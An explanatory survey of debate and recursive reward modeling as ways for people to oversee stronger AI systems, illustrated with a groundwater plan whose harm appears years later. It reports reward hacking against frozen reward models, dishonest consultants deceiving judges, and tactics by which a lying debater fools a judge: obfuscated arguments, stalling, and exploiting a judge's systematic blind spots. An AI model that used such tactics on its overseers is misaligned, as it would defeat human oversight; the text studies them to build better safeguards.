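# Debate and recursive reward modeling for judging long-horizon consequences

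## Delayed harms and two ways of helping a human judge

Debate and recursive reward modeling are two proposals for helping people judge the work of AI systems that know more or reason better than they do. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, and each earns its reward by winning the judge's verdict. In recursive reward modeling, AI assistants help a person evaluate another AI system, which learns from those evaluations. Irving, Christiano and Amodei described debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Leike, Krueger and colleagues described recursive reward modeling at DeepMind in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018).

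Some consequences of a decision appear long after someone approves it. Suppose a coastal farming district asks an AI system for an irrigation plan, and the system proposes pumping more groundwater. In the first year, harvests rise and water costs fall. The plan does well on every measure the district keeps, and the farmers are pleased. In the tenth year, seawater reaches the wells and the fields stop producing crops. This is a delayed harm, a bad consequence that nobody can observe when evaluating the output, however careful and honest they are.

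### Why training on approval favours early results

Developers usually train AI systems on human approval with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, and developers use those ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score a person would give. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs earn higher predicted scores. Anything the raters miss has no effect on the training. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models to sound truthful, whether or not they are.

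The same reasoning applies to harm. Let *g* be the gain a rater can see from a plan, and *h* the harm that comes later. The plan is worth *g* − *h*, but the rater can only score *g* minus a guess at *h*, and the guess is zero when nothing points to the harm. Suppose a cautious irrigation plan has *g* = 10 and *h* = 0, and a heavy-pumping plan has *g* = 12 and *h* = 30. A rater who sees no sign of the harm prefers heavy pumping by 2 points, but it leaves the district 28 points worse off than the cautious plan would. If pumping harder always brings a bigger first harvest, training will push the system towards more pumping, and so more harm, even if the system has no intention to deceive.

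Leike and colleagues build reward modeling on the assumption that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". This is plausible for a backflip or a finished essay. But the official rates the irrigation plan before its outcome exists, and so has to evaluate a forecast, which may be no easier than drawing up a good plan.

Researchers have seen AI systems learn to exploit a rater's blind spots in tasks where the true result could be measured separately. Leike and colleagues reproduce a plot from Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who froze a reward model for Atari games and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's score for the agent rose while the agent's real game score plummeted. This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward by exploiting errors in how reward is assigned. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces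 Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found the same pattern in mathematics with a weaker AI model in place of the human rater. Reward rose as the share of correct answers fell. They could detect the fall because they had an answer key, and they note that without one, developers cannot tell when to stop training. For a delayed harm, the correct answer becomes known only years after training has finished.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) extends the worry from single models to whole societies. Trial and error is a powerful way to reach goals that people can measure easily over a short period. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many persuasion strategies and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is less useful for helping Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded.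 Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between raising reported life satisfaction and helping someone live a good life. Machine learning makes it much easier to search for strategies, which widens the advantage of goals that people can measure. He expects people at first to notice where their measures fall short and improve them, but eventually the corrections become too complicated for unaided human reasoning. There may be no particular moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

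Christiano made the point about raters more precisely in the discussion under the post. He thought developers could probably build systems that do only what people would rate as acceptable on video, and that the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. A rater would have to engage with facts beyond human comprehension to see the problem. Carl Shulman replied that such a halfway state would be unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and reverse much of the damage.

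Christiano's post describes a scenario and offers no measurements, and his own median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. A crux of his exchange with Shulman is whether AI systems can show people harms they would otherwise miss. The recovery Shulman describes depends on this help, and debate and recursive reward modeling are attempts to build it into training.

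### The debate game

Irving and colleagues define the simplest version of debate in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making statements.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

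The judge needs to be told what counts as winning, and one suggested instruction is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debates serve as training, so once training is over, a user can stop after step 2 and take the answer.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, answer Alaska and Bali respectively. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who heard no more would choose it. Alice then says that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, which makes Alaska look right after all. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. It does not end when the judge feels sure, since the judge felt sure of Bali before remembering the passport. A debater also may not switch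 answers. If Alice drops Alaska at her second turn and proposes Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was enough to defeat her original answer.

A debate therefore follows one line of argument and leaves out the rest, such as the beaches, the climate in February, and the price of flights. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. An amateur cannot assess a professional's moves, but can watch two professionals play one game, count the score, and learn something about which is stronger. Irving and colleagues support the comparison with complexity theory results about idealised judges and perfect play.

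With human judges and trained models, debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." This assumption is called truth advantage. If it holds, a debater who lies can expect to lose, and self-play training, in which a system competes against copies of itself, should push both debaters towards honesty. If it fails, the same training produces skilled liars. Irving and colleagues treat it as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. They acknowledge that it could fail because people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind.

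The rules allow both debaters to give the same answer. Irving and colleagues stress that no one is forced to lie, whereas in a courtroom or a school debate somebody must defend the weaker side. They hope that training settles into a state where both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Their experiments nevertheless assign one debater to be honest and the other to lie, because if the honest debater beats every liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to play well would learn it without being told to.

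They also want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Admitting ignorance may often be the right answer for consequences ten years away. They concede that the rule is delicate, because debate becomes useless if "nobody can know" wins every time.

In the irrigation example, the hope is that a debater who knows about the seawater has a strong incentive to mention it, because a convincing warning wins the game. Irving and colleagues make a similar argument about answers too long for a judge to read. They argue that if Bob constructs an answer with bad consequences, Alice can warn of them during the debate. This requires Alice to know of the danger and to make some statement about it that the judge can assess. The vacation debate included such a statement, which anyone could check by calling the passport office.

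### Recursive reward modeling

Leike and colleagues start from tasks whose results a person cannot evaluate unaided. The domain may be very technical, such as machine code, or very complex, such as a corporate network, or the task may have "delayed effects (e.g. introduction of a new gene into an existing ecosystem)". Recursive reward modeling was therefore meant to address delayed harms from the beginning.

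In recursive reward modeling, the user first trains an assistant, A(1), on a task narrow enough to evaluate directly. At each later step *k*, the previous assistant, A(*k*−1), helps the user evaluate the work of the new system, A(*k*), and the user's assisted judgments become the training signal for A(*k*). The assistant can look up background information, summarise large amounts of data, interpret the internal workings of A(*k*), or solve a sub-problem the user gives it. The user still gives the rating, but the assistants do more of the work behind it with each step.

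Without assistants, a user training a system to write fantasy novels would have to read every novel to the end. Assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, and each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel. Leike and colleagues also give the example of a research paper, where an assistant checks whether the experiments were done properly.

Two conditions have to hold. The assistant's job must be simpler and narrower than the job it helps to evaluate, or the recursion never reaches a task that people can evaluate unaided. The user must also divide the evaluation so that the parts cover everything, because the new system may push any neglected aspect in an undesirable direction. The paper leaves open whether one assistant's mistakes grow larger at the next step. For delayed harms, coverage is the hard condition to meet. An evaluator can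 examine the whole of a novel or a research paper, but the new gene's later effects can only be predicted. Assistants could help by summarising the ecological literature, running population models and listing the species at risk, but the evaluation would still omit any species that nobody thought to ask about.

Leike and colleagues suggest that one AI system could propose how to divide the evaluation while another criticises the proposal's omissions. This makes the method similar to debate. They also suggest judging a proposed division by its real-world results, which would work well for effects that appear within weeks but poorly for effects that take ten years.

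### Claims that people can check now, later or never

Both methods have a person judge an easier claim in place of one that is too hard to judge. It therefore matters a good deal when, if ever, anyone can find out whether the easier claim is true.

Some claims can be checked now, such as claims about the salt content of the well nearest the sea, what a short story says about its hero, or the answer to a mathematics problem. Others can be checked only later, such as a claim that the wells will turn salty within ten years. Some counterfactual claims can never be checked. Once the district has pumped the water, nobody can observe how it would have fared under the cautious plan.

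Irving and colleagues briefly address this. Debaters may show the judge small pieces of evidence, and debate only works if those pieces cannot be lies. Debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. A claim that can be checked later is like a coin that is revealed, but only long after the judge's verdict has been used in training.

A judge can still check part of an argument about delayed harms, because such arguments usually depend on facts about the present. A debater who warns of seawater intrusion can cite this month's reading from the coastal well, and the judge can have someone repeat the measurement. But the judge has to rely on argument for the inference from that reading to what will happen in the tenth year.

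Nearly all experiments on debate use claims that can already be checked, because experimenters need an answer key to count how often the judge was right. Michael and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. This information asymmetry stands in for the greater knowledge of a future AI system. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses questions from the same collection. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) covers claims about COVID-19 and the climate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because they could verify the answers,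 but they say that debate is most needed for tasks that have no answer key, such as open-ended research.

The story experiments don't test debate about delayed harms. In these experiments, the decisive evidence already exists, and both debaters have read it and can quote it to the judge word for word. A debater warning about harm in the tenth year has no such passage to quote.

### Why experimenters compare debate with consultancy

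Judges may do well after a debate because they have read several hundred words from well-informed debaters, and one informed adviser might have helped them as much. To find out what the opponent adds, Michael and colleagues designed a comparison condition called consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions before deciding. The consultant has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. The researchers also doubled the consultant's text allowance, so that the judge could receive as much material per round as from two debaters.

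Consultancy is meant to be a worst-case version of RLHF. In both, a non-expert relies on a single expert who may not be trustworthy. RLHF may teach a model to mislead as a side effect, for example by flattering the user's opinions, while in consultancy the expert deliberately tries to mislead the judge half of the time. With human debaters and consultants, judges reached 84% accuracy after debate and 74% after consultancy. Dishonest consultants deceived judges in 40% of cases.

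In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had been unable to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This failure matters for delayed harms because an adviser who favours the irrigation plan can hide the seawater problem without saying anything false, just by not mentioning it, and a judge who has never heard of the problem will not ask. Carro and colleagues also found that debate helped people correct what they already believed, raising their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left accuracy about the same.

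A fair objection to this baseline is that a model trained with RLHF may be right much more than half of the time. A consultant made to defend falsehoods in half of its sessions is therefore an unusually poor adviser, which makes debate look better by comparison. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) states this condition when summarizing earlier experiments, reporting that judges are less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant is given the wrong answer to defend half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison. In both conditions, the judge sees a problem and a stronger model's proposed answer. Debate adds a critic, and nobody in the consultancy has to argue for a falsehood.

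*Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts a finding by Khan and colleagues (2024) that judges agree more readily with stronger consultants, and so become less accurate as the consultants improve. Debate's lead over consultancy can therefore widen even when debate itself gets no better, so some experimenters also test a judge who answers without help. This is a harder comparison for debate. Carro and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that debate has not consistently beaten the unaided judge when debaters have no hidden text to draw on.

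## Theorems about when honest debaters win

The first formal argument for debate came from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a simple algorithm and show that it can settle a very large class of questions when two debaters argue in front of it. Their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes. Most later theory tries to drop one of these assumptions.

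### From a lone judge to a debate

Let *H* be an algorithm that reads a statement and outputs 1 for true or 0 for false. It runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or cube. Computer scientists use this as a rough definition of a practical algorithm. *H* stands for a judge with limited time who never makes a mistake.

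Working alone, such judges can decide the problems in the class P, which polynomial-time algorithms can solve. If a persuader shows the judge a piece of evidence, *x*, the judge only has to check it rather than find it. Filling in a huge Sudoku grid may take far too long, but anyone can check a completed grid by reading its rows, columns and boxes. The problems that can be decided this way form the class NP, where the answer is yes exactly when some *x* makes *H* output 1.

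One persuader is not enough for a question like "Can the first player force a win?", because no single piece of evidence rules out every reply. Irving and colleagues therefore add an opponent. Alice chooses *x*, Bob sees it and chooses *y*, and the judge looks at both. Alice can be sure of winning if there is an *x* for which the judge sides with her whatever *y* Bob chooses. In a longer debate, she can be sure of winning if she has a first move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a second move, and so on, until the judge checks the final position and sides with her.

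| Who speaks | When the answer is yes | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | *H*(*q*) = 1 | P |
| Alice | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1 | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| Both, for polynomially many turns | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

In the table, *q* is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved this.

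The short proof starts from the textbook result that every PSPACE problem has an alternating formula like the one in the last row, with a polynomial-time *H* at the end. Alice makes the "there is" choices and Bob makes the "for every" choices, so if both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when the formula is true.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that adding cross-examination, a rule that lets a debater hold the opponent to the details of earlier statements, enlarges the class of problems that debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP.

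### Finding one wrong step among 1,024

PSPACE includes long simulations, which makes the theorem look promising for delayed harms. Suppose Alice claims that the coastal wells will still be fresh after ten years of heavy pumping, and bases this on a computer simulation of the aquifer. The simulation has 1,024 steps of about three and a half days each. Every step computes the aquifer's next state from its current state by a fixed rule, with no randomness. The judge has time to check one step. Irving and colleagues give a protocol for this case:

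1. Alice states the condition of the aquifer after step 1,024 and after step 512.
2. Bob names the half that contains an error. If Alice's state at step 512 is wrong, he picks the first half. If it is right, he picks the second.
3. Alice states the condition at the midpoint of that half, and Bob chooses again.
4. After ten choices, a single step is left in dispute, because 1,024 is 2 multiplied by itself ten times. The judge runs that step and sees who is right.

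If Alice lied about the final state, the disputed stretch begins with a correct state and ends with a wrong one. Cutting it in two always leaves a half that also begins correctly and ends wrongly, and Bob can choose that half. If Alice told the truth throughout, every choice leads Bob to a step that checks out. Her best strategy is therefore to be honest from the start. Each round halves the stretch, so a simulation with about a million steps needs only about ten more rounds than one with a thousand.

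Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below some enormous limit. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range, Bob says which half's count is wrong, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single number. The judge does some addition and subtraction and tests whether that number is prime.

The protocol works only for deterministic simulations, in which no step involves chance. Even then, the judge has checked only that one step follows the simulation's own rule. If the programmers left seawater out of the model, Alice can compute all 1,024 steps correctly, win the debate, and still be wrong about the wells. Bob would need to challenge the model itself, but the judge can't determine whether a model is adequate by checking a single step of the calculation.

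### What the theorem assumes

Perfect play is a strong assumption. To choose the right half every time, Bob has to know the correct state at every midpoint. In this example he can find it by running the simulation, but harder PSPACE problems require far more computation than any real machine can do. The theorem assumes both debaters can do this computation, so it doesn't cover training that produces weaker debaters.

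The judge must also decide the last step without error, because debaters narrow the argument to one small claim and the whole verdict depends on how the judge rules on it. The claim must be one the judge can check directly, such as whether state 388 follows from state 387.

Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They use the results to argue that, in principle, weak supervision need not limit what a system can learn to do honestly.

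### When revealing facts is enough

Kovařík and Carey ask which debates lead to true answers in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019). In their general model, both debaters see the true state of the world and choose their answers simultaneously. They take turns arguing, the judge runs one experiment, and the debater with the higher reward supplies the final answer. The error is the distance between that answer and the truth. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if perfect play always results in zero error.

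Kovařík and Carey then study a very simple version called feature debate. The world is a long list of facts, or features, and each argument reveals one of them. Each debater gets *N* turns. The judge starts with correct probabilities for every possible world, updates them without error, and rewards whichever debater's answer is closer to the judge's final belief. Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters don't lie about individual features, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could test it.

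Feature debate with *N* turns per debater is truth-promoting whenever the answer depends on at most *N* features, because either debater can then reveal all the relevant facts alone, whatever the opponent does. With fewer turns than relevant features, the guarantee can fail.

For example, suppose the wells will turn salty if and only if seawater lies close by, the rock lets it through, and no layer of clay blocks it. The judge gives each condition an independent probability of 50%, and all three are true. If the honest debater has three turns, it can reveal them all, and the judge becomes certain of the harm. If each debater has only two turns, the honest debater can reveal only two conditions, while the opponent spends its turns on facts about crop prices. The judge ends at 50%. Neither debater has lied, but the opponent has wasted turns and kept the judge from learning the answer. Kovařík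 and Carey count the incentive to stall among those that their simple model shares with real debates.

The judge in this model is much better than any person because it holds correct probabilities for every possible world. The debaters are also unusually well informed. Kovařík and Carey mention an extension in which each debater has only a partial view of the world, which is more realistic for an aquifer that nobody has fully mapped.

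### Obfuscated arguments

A more serious difficulty arises when the debaters have limited computing power. A debater can then make an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument with so many steps that neither debater can find the flaw, even when one knows the conclusion is wrong. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after it came up in human debates about physics during her work with Paul Christiano and others.

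Suppose Alice defends heavy pumping with a 100-step argument. One step is false, and the conclusion depends on every step. Bob has good independent reasons to believe the conclusion is wrong, perhaps from a different kind of analysis, but neither he nor Alice can tell which step is false. The rules require him to challenge one step. If he picks at random, he has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. Otherwise, the judge examines a correct step and Alice wins.

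Bob could tell the judge that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument of 100 steps. The judge would see nearly the same thing both times: a long argument, a general doubt, and a step that looks fine. Checking more steps helps slowly, since 20 different steps chosen at random have a 20% chance of including the flaw.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two secret primes. A fast test can establish that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows from the test that she is wrong, but to choose the right range he would have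 to find a factor, and widely used encryption depends on this being infeasible.

In the halving protocol, Bob could always identify the bad half because the theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power. If his computing power is limited, a liar can win by making an easy question depend on hard ones. Recursive reward modeling has a related weakness, since an evaluator who splits a task into parts may create some that no assistant can evaluate.

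### Writing the whole argument out

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023, in which the honest debater and the judge both need only a practical amount of computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the method avoids obfuscation by giving up recursion. Alice must write out her complete argument in steps small enough for a human to judge. Bob reads it and points to a wrong step, and the judge examines that step.

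This prevents Alice's trick with the prime numbers. She can no longer claim in one line that a vast range contains no factors, because she would have to write out a division for every candidate, and there are too many. An honest debater can write out the fast test instead. In the 100-step irrigation argument, Alice would have to expand every step until nothing was hidden, and Bob could then find the flaw by reading.

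The drawback is that arguments can become very long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that proposes a large change to a computer program. It would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, and answer every plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that an argument that is short in a form an AI can judge may become impossibly long in a form a human can judge. For example, an AI system might quickly recognise a pattern in thousands of groundwater records but be unable to write a complete justification that the district's officials could follow. Recursion was attractive because it let the debaters skip most of that text.

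### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion and changes what each side must do. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, never has to find the error. He gives probabilities, and Alice has to find something wrong with them. In slightly simplified form, the steps are:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how probable he thinks a yes is. Alice's opening reward rises with the probability Bob gives to her answer.
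2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The rules combine these probabilities into a new estimate for the question. If it differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same amount. If she predicted the wrong direction, she pays.
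5. Alice chooses one subclaim to be the next question, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. In the last round the human judge answers the remaining question, and Alice wins or loses according to how far Bob's estimate was from that answer.

In the earlier argument with 100 steps, Bob believes that exactly one step is false but doesn't know which. He therefore gives each step a 99% chance of being true and the conclusion no chance. These estimates are consistent with each other, so Alice can expect to gain only by finding a step where 99% is badly wrong. If she picks a step at random and bets that Bob is too pessimistic, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so her average gain is zero. Bob now wins when neither side can find the flaw.

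Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who keeps her from gaining by dishonesty on average, and who needs only a limited amount of computation beyond hers. The limit is large because it includes a factor of 2 to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so the theorem suits arguments arranged in layers with a few subclaims each. The proof constructs Bob using a procedure that needs access to the true answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find one.

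To win, an honest Alice must know the correct answer to every subclaim, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts do not add up to a large doubt about the whole. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρ* × *ε* of being wrong. A smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument.

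Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. A sixth of all the studies would have to be overturned to eliminate the majority, and the argument has a *ρ* of 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all hold has a *ρ* of 100, since a 1% doubt about each step can be enough to overturn the conclusion. Even if Alice is honest and knows that all 100 steps are correct, she gains only 0.01 by exposing Bob's doubt about one of them.

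When stability fails, dishonest arguments still lose, but some true arguments lose too. The judge cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prefer to reject both. They add that Alice needs only one stable argument for her conclusion, and that training would encourage her to look for one.

This is a sensible default when Alice argues that a plan is safe, but it is less comforting when she warns of a delayed harm. Evidence from dozens of wells and many similar districts could make a stable case against heavy pumping. But a warning may depend on a single causal chain, in which pumping lowers the water table, the pressure falls, seawater moves inland and salt reaches the wells. If any link could break the argument, a correct warning may go unrewarded. That would not show that the plan is safe, because the protocol treats an unstable argument for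 safety the same way.

The guarantee also concerns averages. If training finds the right equilibrium and the assumptions nearly always hold, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly, but any particular verdict can be wrong. When the conditions for honest success are missing, Alice's average reward falls below a known level, which would warn developers. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the paper's current authors found and corrected the error.

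### How much of a debate the judge has to read

Human judges have limited time, so it matters how much of a debate they have to look at. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits of the question and transcript that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict.

In the basic protocol, Alice and Bob debate the result of a computation. Any computation can be broken into elementary operations, called gates, that each combine two bits. Alice writes down the result of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then that gate's result and two inputs, and checks whether the result is correct for those inputs. For a computation with *s* gates, the pointer takes log₂ *s* bits, and the result and inputs take three more. The judge reads 13 bits for a computation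 with 1,024 gates and 43 for one with a trillion.

More generally, the problems that a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some fixed advice for each question length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the judge needs to read only around 20 bits of a million-bit question. Twenty is the minimum when the answer depends on all million bits, and the actual number can be a few times higher when the computation is large. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read barely lowers the minimum.

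The theorem reduces only how much the judge has to read. Alice may still have to write a transcript as long as the whole computation, and the theorem again assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list several open problems, including debaters with limited power, human judgments about values, and whether debates between real language models scale in this way. The judge also needs no expertise to read whether a gate's output is 0 or 1, but may need years of training to decide whether one salinity reading supports a forecast.

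### Judges who make mistakes

All of these results depend on the judge answering the small question correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* relaxes this requirement for a related set-up, in which one AI system makes a claim and a person tests it with a series of checks, sometimes carrying one out wrongly. Each additional check makes a false claim less likely to survive, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail by accident.

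The trade-off is severe for long arguments. A judge who tests randomly chosen steps of the flawed 100-step argument needs 299 checks to bring the chance of missing the flaw below 5%. If the judge wrongly fails one good step in a hundred and rejects the argument at the first failure, that many checks would lead them to accept a sound argument only about 5% of the time. Debate avoids the need for so many checks when Bob can point to the flawed step. Obfuscation removes this advantage by preventing Bob from locating the flaw.

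Random errors by the judge do less harm than systematic ones. If a judge in the halving protocol gets a random 10% of steps wrong, an honest debater still wins 90% of the time, so honesty remains the better strategy. Now suppose the judge gets only 1% of steps wrong, but always the same kind, perhaps those in which salt water moves beneath fresh water. Alice can put her one false step there and calculate everything else correctly. Bob finds the false step and points to it, as he should in theory, but the judge approves it, so Alice wins every time.

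This is judge hacking, a form of reward hacking that exploits a judge's systematic errors. According to Carro and colleagues, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata (2026) showed that these errors could let dishonest debaters win recursive debates, and argued that a judge's worst-case accuracy matters more than the average because a debater can choose which claims the judge will face. Human judges make systematic errors, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether rhetorical strategies that exploit them give one side an advantage in debates with known answers.

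Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest, on theoretical grounds, that a diverse jury could reduce the risk. The idea goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If seven jurors decide independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 87% of the time, but if each is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right just 13% of the time. Diversity matters more than numbers against a debater who is looking for a weak point. If each of three jurors has a different blind spot, the other two will reject a false step that fools one of them, but the extra jurors don't help if all three share the same blind spot.

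Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. Human groups that weighted votes by confidence improved from 45.8% accuracy before the debate to 65.3% after it. Single human judges in the same study gained 16 points, and the difference between that and the groups' 19.5 is weak evidence that the jury added much. In panels of AI judges built on the same model and given the same false belief, majority voting preserved the shared error, as Voudouris and colleagues had predicted.

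The effect of discussion among jurors depended on the makeup of the panel. In three-member panels of identical AI judges, a lone juror with the correct answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone juror with the wrong answer abandoned it 17.7% of the time. In mixed panels the pattern reversed, and lone jurors abandoned the correct answer 18.7% of the time and adopted it 25.8% of the time. Carro and colleagues call these results preliminary, partly because the mixed panels varied both the underlying models and their assigned personas. Their debaters also argued for assigned statements and did not search for the jurors' blind spots, so the experiment did not test the worst case that worries Voudouris and colleagues.

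### What a proof can establish about human judgment

The prover-estimator theorem models the human as an oracle, a device that answers any question in a single step. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that formal analyses of this kind treat the human's judgments as defining what is correct. The theorem therefore includes no separate standard by which a judgment could be wrong.

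A proof can therefore show that, under its assumptions, debate leads a judge with little time to the conclusion that the same judge's answers to all the small questions would support. That conclusion is usually true for questions about arithmetic or computer code, but it may be false for the irrigation plan. If the judge would accept "ten years of stable readings mean the wells are safe", that step counts as correct under the theorem, and an honest debater in the theorem's sense is one who agrees with it, even though seawater could still reach the wells.

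Two reasonable judges may disagree about a small informal claim even when the facts are available. Whether a plan is "sustainable", for example, depends on how a judge understands the word. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust conclusions that depend on precisely combining many imprecise judgments, and their notion of stability formalizes this distrust. They suggest that future protocols could require machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for less precise ones.

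Theorems are more decisive when they show that a debate protocol is flawed. If factoring is as hard as people believe, the prime-number example shows that simple recursive debate cannot guarantee honesty when debaters have limited computing power. No experiment on favorable examples could remove that objection. Only experiments with people can establish whether human judges are accurate enough for the better protocols to work.

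## OpenAI's first debate experiments, 2018 to 2020

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment alongside their theoretical work. AI systems in 2018 were too weak to argue in sentences, so the experiment was a game about pictures, with computer programs as both the debaters and the judge. Over the next two years, researchers at OpenAI replaced the programs with people, who debated photographs and then physics problems.

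### Arguing about a digit one pixel at a time

The game uses MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The debaters see the whole image, while the judge sees only a few of its pixels. In 2018, Irving and colleagues could not easily arrange for debaters to reason better than their judge, so they gave the debaters more information instead.

The judge is a neural network. Irving and colleagues trained it to name the digit from six randomly chosen nonzero pixels, meaning pixels from the white pen stroke. It was right 59.4% of the time, and a second judge trained on four pixels was right 48.2% of the time. They then left both judges unchanged, because training a judge during the debates would have required the correct answers, which would not be available in a real debate.

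The six-pixel game has three steps:

1. The honest debater names the true digit, and the liar names a wrong one.
2. They take turns revealing one nonzero pixel each, until the judge has six.
3. The judge's network gives every digit a score. The debater whose digit scores higher wins, and the scores of the other eight digits are ignored.

Neither debater can misreport a pixel, but the liar can choose true pixels that mislead. The debaters choose moves with Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that tries many continuations and favours moves that tend to lead to wins. They try 10,000 continuations per move and can consult the judge's network on each one. The experiment therefore comes close to the perfect play that the theorems assume, but it does not test whether training would produce debaters this good.

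Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies about an image. If the liar won any of these games, they counted the image as a win for the liar. They also tested a harder version in which the liar doesn't have to name a digit in advance and wins if the judge settles on any wrong one.

| Pixels | Judge given random pixels | Debate without commitment | Debate with commitment |
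|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate helped in both versions, but much more when the liar had to declare its digit in advance. If the image shows a 7 and the liar has declared a 1, the honest debater can use its three pixels to show the bar across the top, which a 1 usually lacks. It can choose different pixels if the liar has declared a 9. Without a declaration, three pixels have to rule out all nine wrong digits, and the liar can wait to see which one still looks possible. Irving and colleagues think short debates can work because the opponent has far fewer possibilities to cover once a debater has declared its argument.

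The order of play also mattered more without commitment. With four pixels, the honest debater won 51.0% of the time when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. With commitment, the figures were 83.8% and 86.7%.

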